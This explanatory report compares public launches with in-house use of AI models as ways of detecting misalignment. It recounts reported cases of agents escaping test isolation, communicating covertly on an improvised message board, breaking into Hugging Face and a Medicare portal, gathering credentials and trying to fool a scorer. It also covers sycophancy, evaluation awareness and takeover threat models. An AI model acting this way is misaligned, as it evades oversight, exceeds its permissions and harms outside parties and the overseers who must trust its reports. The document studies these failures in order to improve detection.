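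Mythos was not misaligned in either account, since the agencies had asked it to look for flaws. But the test suggests that a misaligned model with permission to run code on such a network might quickly find weaknesses in it. A misaligned model could also leave some flaws out of its report, and its users would then think the network safer than it was. They could guard against this by planting flaws and checking that the model reports them, or by repeating the test with a different model.

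Running a model on a network with no internet connection limits some of the harm it could do, because it can't easily copy itself elsewhere, even if it finds many security flaws. But the isolation also makes it harder for the developer to learn of a fault, and even if Anthropic did learn of one, it couldn't alter or switch off the Pentagon's copies of Claude.

Targeting work gives a model influence over decisions that nobody can reverse. When a model sorts images and drafts reports on possible targets, an officer still approves each strike, but how well that safeguard works depends on how much time the officer has to examine the evidence behind the report. If training has taught the model to sound certain because users preferred confident reports, it might present doubtful targets as clear ones. A shared model could repeat this error in every similar case across a campaign, whereas an exhausted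 analyst makes scattered errors that colleagues may catch. Correcting the model afterwards wouldn't undo the deaths, although the number of strikes that officers approve does limit the harm.

Offensive cyber work may leave even less room for a person to step in. An agency that lets a model attack foreign networks, as the NSA reportedly does with Mythos under human direction, gives it hacking tools and permission to use them. The model could then exceed its orders with a single command, such as one that attacks a hospital's server to reach a military one. The damage would happen on machines that the agency doesn't control. The foreign government would also have no good way to tell whether the attack was an accident or an order, and might retaliate before anyone could explain. If that led to a war, the harm would last long after engineers had rebuilt the network from backups.

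### Public products

Public products give AI systems modest access but have enormous numbers of users. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code covered about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The company says users spend an average of 20 hours a week on the tool, which would total 4.7 million hours a week for the people in the analysis. If Anthropic's 30,000 in-house agents all ran around the clock, they would run for about 5 million hours a week. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one customer can run several agents and the analysis covered only some customers, but they suggest that having few people involved no longer keeps in-house use small.

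The customers' agents have access to a far wider range of systems. A business may let an agent answer its email, change its website, pay invoices and search its customer records. Much of the damage from a fault would be reversible, since the firm can restore deleted files from a backup and ask a supplier to return a mistaken payment. But nobody can make customers' medical details private again once an agent has posted them online. Unlike an ordinary software bug at one firm, a fault in a public product could appear at thousands of businesses in the same week, because they may all use the same model and encounter the conditions that trigger the fault. The people who normally fix such problems would then all be busy at once.

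Outsiders know little about how companies have prepared for such harm. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 leading agents and draws on public information and correspondence with their developers. It found that most developers share little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. Businesses often have to find out for themselves what an agent might do with access to their accounts.

If a misaligned public model were persuasive enough, it could also do harm through people, without access to any machine. It could talk to a very large number of people, adjust its arguments to each one, and ask for money, passwords or political support. Even if the company switched the model off in an afternoon, the people it had persuaded would keep their beliefs. The same ability might work on a few engineers or generals, who could do more for it than most members of the public.

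### Would a takeover from inside be harder?

Public launches and internal use are hardest to compare when a misaligned model tries to take control from people altogether. The AI Futures post that warns against delaying launches concedes that a model would need to be more capable to do this from inside a company than after a public release. If that is right, a public release brings the danger forward because a weaker model could pose it.

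A misaligned model released to the public has far more people to exploit, including careless ones, than one used only inside the company. An internal model would have to deceive specialists who know that it might be misaligned, or take over their computers, before it could do much harm outside the company.

But the claim mixes up several kinds of access. The copy that a customer uses normally runs on the company's machines in a separate session, without access to its own weights. An in-house agent that helps with training may work much closer to those weights and to the large stock of chips needed to run them. A model might therefore need less skill to steal its own weights from inside the company, but it would probably need more skill to win over a large part of society from there. Keeping a model in-house doesn't reliably contain it either, since AI agents have already broken out of test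 environments and into other firms' systems.

Those who fear hidden use can reply that control of research comes first, because a model too weak to take over might still shape a successor that is strong enough. On this argument, the skill needed to take over after release should be compared with the skill needed to pass on a fault, which may be quite low, since the goblins were passed on without any.

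This reply depends on the fault lasting. Anthropic raises the possibility that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent but less understood. A simple calculation shows what that would require. Suppose a model misbehaves in one action in 10,000, and each new generation misbehaves *m* times as often as the one before. After *n* generations, the rate is:

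rate = mⁿ ÷ 10,000

If *m* is 3, then after five generations the model misbehaves in about one action in 41. If *m* is 0.5, because a new base and better training halve the fault rate each time, the rate falls to one in 320,000. The argument about accidental faults therefore depends on whether *m* is above or below one, and nobody has measured *m* for misalignment in frontier models. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that *m* could differ between versions built on the same base and a model built on a new one.

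A model that deliberately preserves its goals might restore whatever training had removed, so the fault wouldn't fade in the same way. But that takes planning, knowledge of the training process and the ability to get past reviewers, which are much the same skills a takeover from inside would require. The reply based on control of research is most persuasive for faults that spread by accident and for models already close to human researchers in skill. It is less persuasive for the models in between, which might try to sabotage their successors but do it clumsily.

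### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could estimate *m* fairly directly by planting a known fault in a model and having that model do ordinary work on a successor, such as writing training data, grading answers and changing code, under a company's normal review. They would then measure the fault in the successor and repeat the process for several generations, with both old and new base models. If the fault usually faded, public release would look like the more serious danger for faults of that kind. If it held steady or grew, the argument about research would be much stronger.

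To test the claim about capability, researchers could instead give models of increasing ability the same hidden goal in two simulated settings, one built like an AI company and one like the open internet, and record how capable a model must be to succeed in each. The result would be a rough guide at best, because a simulated internet has no real people to persuade and a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

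Better records from the companies would help with both questions. CSET judges the existing evidence too weak to measure or forecast automated AI research, and says almost all of it comes from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics for how far the automation has gone and whether human oversight is keeping up. The most useful number for this dispute would be the share of changes to training code and data that no person reads before they take effect. Anthropic's figure of 26% measures how much of the research Claude leads, but a model that led only a small part could still do lasting harm if that part included the training data and nobody was checking it.

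## Whether public use uncovers misalignment in time

The main safety argument for a public launch is that millions of people will soon see whatever is wrong with the model. When the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments in July 2025, its developer, xAI, credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it to identify the problem quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). If xAI is right, public use lowers (b), the chance that a fault goes uncorrected until it can do lasting harm. But public use lowers that chance only if someone sees the fault, recognises it as one and reports it, and the developer then finds the cause and fixes it.

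### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

In post-training, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal probably rewarded agreement, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI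 believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Tests before the launch mostly gave good results. OpenAI also tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Nobody tested for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block launches. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. More time for testing, which critics of rushed launches want, would probably not have helped much unless someone had decided to look for sycophancy.

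OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By the weekend people were complaining about the excessive praise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. One called the updated model "the most misaligned model released to date by anyone". OpenAI was also monitoring early use, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended the episode about five days after the rollout began.

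This was misalignment, since OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave discourages sycophancy and training produced it anyway. The public helped to catch it quickly. But Altman said at the time that the "last couple" of updates had made the model too sycophantic, so a milder form of the fault had probably been in use for longer. Users in the small trial had also rated the new version well. People are bad at spotting a fault that pleases them, so a model that flattered users a little more subtly might have kept its high ratings and stayed in use.

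OpenAI was still adjusting ChatGPT's tone eighteen months later. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes an October 2026 update meant to make the free version briefer and less flattering. In OpenAI's own tests, the updated model made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six measures, and its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. Users would have struggled to notice a change of that size, because each sees only a few answers and may not know which are wrong. OpenAI gave no sample conversations or comparisons to show the reduction in flattery, so outsiders had little evidence to judge it by.

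### Grok's old instructions

Grok answers people publicly on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed code that feeds into Grok and accidentally restored outdated instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok then praised Hitler and made sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames. Users shared screenshots, and X deleted some of the posts several hours after they appeared, ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* reports. The faulty update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

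xAI looked for the cause by varying the instructions and watching how the replies changed. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines it blamed. They told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. With these instructions, Grok was liable to echo extremist posts. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

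In The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, xAI says the cause of the posts was independent of the underlying language model, which would make it a configuration error. That explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had updated Grok's public instructions, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI had therefore deliberately pushed Grok some way in that direction, even if it didn't intend the result. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, also said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a trait of the model than a mistake in its instructions.

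The output was misaligned in the sense used here, assuming xAI didn't intend its chatbot to praise Hitler, but most of the evidence suggests that the cause was the chatbot's instructions rather than goals learned in training. This matters for the comparison with classified use because a military copy of the same model with different instructions might never show the fault. A company can also delete a bad instruction within minutes of finding it. GPT-4o's flattery, by contrast, came from training, so any copy of that version would have had the same fault.

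It isn't clear who noticed Grok's behaviour first. xAI says it observed the replies on the morning of 8 July, but in its first public statement it said it acted after "being made aware" of them. Either way, detection took hours. It was unusually easy because the posts were public and plainly offensive, and anyone could take a screenshot, whereas a conversation with ChatGPT usually has only one reader.

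### Two slower cases from 2026

OpenAI took much longer to explain why its models kept mentioning goblins, even though anyone could see it happening. In November 2025 users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for the check to include those words. Both had become more common, but the increase didn't seem alarming. OpenAI traced the cause only after the launch of GPT-5.4 in early 2026, when its staff and users noticed many more mentions. It compared training answers that contained the words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the "Nerdy" personality favoured the answers that contained them.

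OpenAI removed that personality about four months after the first complaints. The fault came from training, so it counts as misalignment, though a very mild case. Many people saw it, but each mention of a goblin looked like a joke, and only a count across many conversations showed that the model had a habit. Only OpenAI had access to enough conversations to make that count.

A more serious case from 2026 is still only an allegation. In October a family sued OpenAI over the death of a 31-year-old woman in Seattle who had epilepsy. According to Vedomosti's *ChatGPT убил девушку* (2026), ChatGPT gave her a schedule for coming off her medicine, advised her not to tell her doctors and reassured her when her memory began to fail. She died in February, eight months before the lawsuit. If the family is right, the only person who could have noticed the fault was the woman ChatGPT was misleading. The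 general danger was already public, since a user had complained in April 2025 that ChatGPT supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. Detecting a type of fault early doesn't mean that the developer has removed it, or that anyone will notice the next instance in time.

### Rare faults and large numbers

Having many users helps most with uncovering rare faults. If a fault has probability *p* of appearing in a single use, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula used earlier for people with a model's weights.

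The table assumes a fault that occurs once in 10 million uses. The last column also assumes that someone recognises one in every 1,000 occurrences and reports it to someone who can act. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Uses | Chance that the fault occurs at least once | Average number of occurrences | Chance of at least one useful report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 test prompts | 1% | 0.01 | 0.001% |
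| 30 million | 95% | 3 | 0.3% |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 30 billion | Almost 100% | 3,000 | 95% |

A product with a billion uses a day would pass 30 million uses in about 43 minutes, so the fault would almost certainly occur on launch day. Testers with 100,000 prompts would probably never see it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that real test sets often have only hundreds or thousands of prompts.

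However, a fault can occur many times before anyone reports it. If one in 1,000 occurrences led to a useful report, it would take about a month to reach a 95% chance of at least one report, and the fault would have occurred about 3,000 times by then. That delay is tolerable for a silly metaphor but far too long for a leak of medical records. The reporting rate also varies with the type of fault. It must have been very high for Grok's posts, but it might be close to zero for a subtle security flaw in a program, because the customer sees a program that works.

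Developers can find some rare faults without waiting for public use to reveal them. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer, even if most answers to it are fine. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts to predict the highest risk in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous requests were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

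Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that testing a model once per request can miss most of the requests it will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. They also found a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It samples from a copy of the model altered to give unsafe answers more often, then corrects the estimate for that alteration.

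These methods reduce the public's advantage in numbers, though the requests in both experiments mostly concern misuse. The methods also require someone to know which behaviour to look for. A company that had thought to measure sycophancy in April 2025 could have done so with a small test, and OpenAI says it added such tests afterwards. By September 2026 its tests could also catch deception, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Public use is most valuable for finding faults that nobody thought to test for.

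### When a model suspects a test

The formula assumes that every use is equally likely to expose a fault. That assumption fails if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because no number of test prompts would then reveal the fault. Researchers have recently measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use.

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange served a real need. They scored how well each model distinguished tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that scores 0.8 would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 80% of the time. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude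 Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

The scores have some limitations. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in the models' judgements of real exchanges depended on which model had written the exchange, which shouldn't matter. They developed a partial correction for this. Because they asked the models directly, the results measure whether models can recognise tests, not how often they think about tests unprompted. A model might also lie about what it recognises.

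*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports how often models mentioned, without being asked, that they might be in a test. The models acted as research assistants in a simulated AI company, with another model playing the people and tools around them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned in writing first. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% with written reasoning. These figures probably understate how often the models recognise a test, because a model can suspect one without mentioning it. The newer model mentioned tests less often but was slightly better at spotting them when asked.

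Souly and colleagues also compared records of their own staff's coding work with simulations of the same kinds of task. The best model picked out the simulation only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. Models spotted the simulation more easily when the task gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, because they rarely get such work in real life. Testers can therefore imitate everyday work fairly convincingly, but they struggle to imitate the high-stakes work that matters most here.

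There is some evidence that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed models' behaviour on safety tests by strengthening or suppressing the internal signals linked to this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a real assessment in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model so often said it was being tested.

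Public use is valuable evidence about misalignment because customers bring real tasks and a model has less reason to suspect a test. But most of these tasks give a misaligned model nothing to gain by misbehaving. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it can change the training code of another model, and one public use in a million gives it that access. A billion uses would include only 1,000 relevant trials. If the model misbehaves in one in 10,000 of these, the chance that it does so even once is about 10%. The other 999,999,000 uses would make the model look safe without testing for this fault. A clean public record is therefore good evidence about how a model answers questions and does ordinary office work, but weak evidence about how it would behave in an AI company's research or on a classified network.

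### What outsiders can learn from a product

Researchers can learn more from a product than ordinary users can, because they can run controlled comparisons. In an experiment that Vedomosti describes, the company Hirundo asked Qwen3-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write a service for storing secret data and to take special care over security. The researchers varied only the client. They could break into 70% of the versions written for an American client, 59% of those for a Chinese client and 37% of those for a small local football fan club.

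No single customer could have found this, since each would have received only one program and had nothing to compare it with. Nationality can't fully explain the result, because the gap between the American client and the fan club is three times as large as the gap between the two nationalities. Alibaba might have wanted the difference, or the model might have picked up a pattern from its training data. Only the second would be misalignment, and an experiment on the model's answers can't distinguish between them.

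That requires deeper access. Souly and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence about why GPT-5 acted as it did. Researchers can learn more from models whose internal activity they can record. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used simple classifiers on this activity to tell test prompts from real ones, and the classifiers did better than chance in all six models studied. Li and colleagues note that outsiders can't use such methods on closed commercial models. Finding the cause of a fault may also require the training data and reward signals. The developers themselves traced the causes of GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's posts and the goblins, using records outsiders didn't have.

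*On closed-door AI safety research* proposes that companies give outside researchers access to a model's full reasoning, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. Kokotajlo proposes something similar on a larger scale. Neither proposal requires selling the model to the public, so outside scrutiny could provide much of its benefit without a launch.

A launch does add public pressure, which a confidential arrangement may lack. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that the Grok episode may have been good for safety, because an obvious but survivable failure strengthens the case for better practices. Pressure can also reverse a company's deliberate choices. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew hidden limits on what the model could do after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".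 Anthropic had chosen those limits, so the example doesn't involve misalignment, but it shows that customers can get a quick response once they know what to object to.

### What would settle the point

The three cases that developers explained are a poor sample because they include only faults that somebody noticed. Nobody can count the faults that are still undetected in public models. A better record would list every serious fault a company finds in its public and in-house models, including when it began, who first noticed it, how many people had used the model by then and how long the correction took. OpenAI made a start in September 2026 when it disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. If users turned out to notice most faults first, and early enough to prevent serious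 harm, the case for public launches would be much stronger.

A company could also test detection by planting harmless faults in a model and timing how long people take to report them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it might let volunteers try some models before launch, and such a trial would suit this test. The company could plant an odd word that nobody likes and a slight overconfidence that many people might prefer. It would also give the model to its employees and run its automated tests on it. If volunteers found the odd word within a day but never reported the overconfidence, public use would be good at catching embarrassing faults but poor at catching those that matter more in research or intelligence work.

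Faults that appear only when a model has rarely granted access need a different comparison. Developers could search their records for real sessions in which a model had unusually wide permissions, and compare its behavior with that in tests that offered the same permissions. If it behaved worse in the real sessions, its good test results would be weak evidence of safety, and the number of ordinary conversations it had completed without trouble would be even weaker evidence.

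## Whether AI companies notice misalignment in systems used in-house

If a model used only by its developer misbehaves, there are no customers to report it. The only people who might notice are the developer's staff, helped by automated monitors, and outsiders whose computers the model gets into. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into a number of outsiders' systems, mostly during training and testing. The dates of those incidents are the best evidence so far of how quickly companies notice what their in-house systems are doing.

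### Days, weeks and months

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents strayed from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after a security alert the day before, and disclosed this on 21 July, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

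A slower case involved Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that the Australian government released in November. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but didn't tell the government until 10 September. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported it.

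The Hugging Face attack, which involved OpenAI's models, prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Fortune (2026). The review found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The intrusions went back to April, and two of the three organisations hadn't noticed them, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

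A wider review found less serious cases. On 18 July, a Claude model under test sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) says a spam filter stopped the tip before detectives saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later.

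| What happened in 2026 | Who noticed | Days until the developer knew | Days until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 | 5 for the breach, 10 for OpenAI's part in it |
| An OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | At most 55 | About 98 |
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic, in a later review | Roughly 80 to 120 for the earliest | Roughly 90 to 120 for the earliest |
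| Claude sent police a false murder tip, 18 July | Anthropic, in a later review | 72 | 83 |

Some delays may have been longer. Anthropic also told the US State Department in October that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025, which would mean that Anthropic took more than a year to find them. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* gives the month but not the year. The list also cannot include incidents that nobody has found.

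OpenAI found the Hugging Face attack within days, with help. Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said the company noticed only well after the threat was over and someone had alerted the FBI. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own network. If the agents had stopped after leaving Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part. In the other three cases, the two companies involved found the problem only when they searched old records, which both began doing because of the Hugging Face attack.

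The Medicare case also shows how much of a delay in disclosure can come from a company not knowing about a breach. The public heard about the breach after roughly 98 days. Up to 55 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded it, another 29 before OpenAI told the government, and about 14 more before the government told the public. A strict reporting rule could have shortened only the last 43 days.

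### Signs that staff saw in May

Some people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble long before the Hugging Face attack. The trouble began in May, during training runs for research models that the company didn't plan to release. OpenAI had given many of the agents no internet access and no way to communicate, but they found ways to get online and left messages for one another in an internal service that became an improvised message board. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and others reaching the internet.

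On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that investigators traced to the message board. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test, Axios reports. A week later, the agents' activity caused the service to fail. The security team repaired and rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the people who led the repair didn't know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. By 8 July the agents had built a new board.

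If the count starts in late May, OpenAI needed nearly eight weeks to understand what was happening, rather than nine days. It had most of the relevant facts for much of that time, but different people held them. The chance that a fault goes uncorrected, (b), therefore depends on whether someone sees it, recognises that a strange log entry is a problem with the model, and tells a person who can stop the run.

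The danger grew with the delay. By 19 July the agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They were pursuing test scores, and OpenAI says no customer data was affected. A model trying to avoid detection could do a lot with the same access.

OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags bad behaviour. Before July it covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the attack occurred. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for. The 27 June alert also reached people who let the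 test continue, so an earlier alert might not have been enough. OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Companies may detect misalignment better in ordinary in-house work than in tests. OpenAI caught the failures of its long-running model during limited in-house use, and Anthropic screens every action on its main internal platform. Companies remove safeguards for hacking tests to learn what a model can do without them, so these tests may show both models and monitoring at their worst.

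Years of public use might not have revealed this fault, even in a model with the same weights, partly because the public version would have had the safeguards that were missing in-house. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding systems during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in public. Ordinary customers also rarely give a model thousands of difficult hacking problems.

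### What the agents wanted

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine why the agents behaved as they did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents on the message board during the attack and the days before it. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

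Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks. In the test, a model has to break into software through a particular flaw and bring back a secret code as proof, but some of the flaws don't allow this. OpenAI says its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on the board.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says the agents took less than four hours to find a way to produce the code for any task without doing the work. They still didn't think they would pass, because they had read about the test online and believed an automated scorer would check how they got the code. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped Hugging Face held records showing how it worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, fooling the scorer seems to have been a stronger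 motive than stealing answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents got the code, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

The agents mostly understood that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group and because they tended to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because its task didn't cover real systems, then treated another agent's message telling it to go ahead as permission. A few refused throughout, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and left.

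This was misalignment by any ordinary standard, since OpenAI hadn't wanted its agents to cheat, communicate or attack another company. It looks more like an extreme form of cheating on a test than a long-term plot. But OpenAI also found agents that had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group later. Safety researchers have long feared that systems with different goals would all seek resources this way, because resources help with almost any goal.

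The fault seems to have developed in training. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the main model, it found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Some received high rewards for answers they got by cheating, which would have encouraged more cheating. OpenAI could in principle have noticed this trend as it happened, weeks before any outsider was at risk.

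The agents also did little to hide from people. They described their plans in their written reasoning, and when Wijk and colleagues saw them consider deception, the aim was to fool the scorer. The delays in the table are therefore for faults that were fairly easy to see once somebody looked. A scheming model of the kind Stix and colleagues describe would probably take longer to catch.

### Bad tests and bad behaviour

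Anthropic's three breaches are harder to classify. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, explains that a misconfigured test let Claude reach real organisations when the exercise should have been isolated and its targets fictional. A model that attacks its assigned target is following its instructions, so up to that point the mistake belongs to the people who connected the test to the wrong network.

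The model's next actions reveal more about its alignment. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. A model that recognises a real company and carries on has a fault that better test design won't remove. If it stops, the incident mainly shows that the AI company needs to check its network settings.

The false police tip falls somewhere between the two. The model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but didn't explicitly prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That makes it look careless rather than deceptive, though a person asked to test a website for murder tips would know not to submit an invented one. In another case, a practice copy of a government form was broken, so a model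 found the real website and submitted the form there, which was a bad way to solve the problem.

The Hugging Face attack also had both kinds of cause. The impossible tasks were a defect in the test, and the agents exploited an internal service with flaws OpenAI hadn't known about. But OpenAI had deliberately cut off internet access, and the agents worked to regain it. Everyday work also includes broken tools and impossible requests, so developers can't dismiss bad behaviour just because a faulty test provoked it.

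Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal for (a), the chance that a system is misaligned, but less for (b). A company that takes three months to notice that its model got into a stranger's computers would be just as slow if the model had done so for worse reasons.

### What outside investigators could see

METR and Redwood's researchers had unusually deep access for outsiders. They read the unedited reasoning from about 1,300 agent runs, spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits from the company. They took no payment. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice with more data when they pointed out gaps.

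OpenAI also decided what Wijk and colleagues would investigate. According to Fortune (2026), it asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, although they say the agreed period began on 26 June and nearly all their data came from the later dates. Both periods exclude the training in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI didn't ask them to examine how the behaviour had arisen, whether similar incidents had happened before, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They couldn't run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals.

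Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. They stand by their conclusions, but a company that can choose its investigators, or decide not to invite any, has some influence over them without asking for it. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, and that this could take weeks or months.

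Outsiders can also test a model before it does any harm. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated setting, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

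Astra's rate is more than four times as high, but that doesn't mean it was four times as likely to attempt an attack. The figures count only completed attacks, so a weaker model that tried and failed would score low. A model that detected signs of a test might also have treated the targets as fair game. Because the filters were off, the result is better evidence about versions that companies use internally than about the one in ChatGPT. It provides an outside estimate, from a body with no product to sell, of how a model might behave in-house.

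The result became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. The test could have given OpenAI a warning before the launch, but its result came too late for customers deciding whether to use the model on its first day.

### What companies have to disclose

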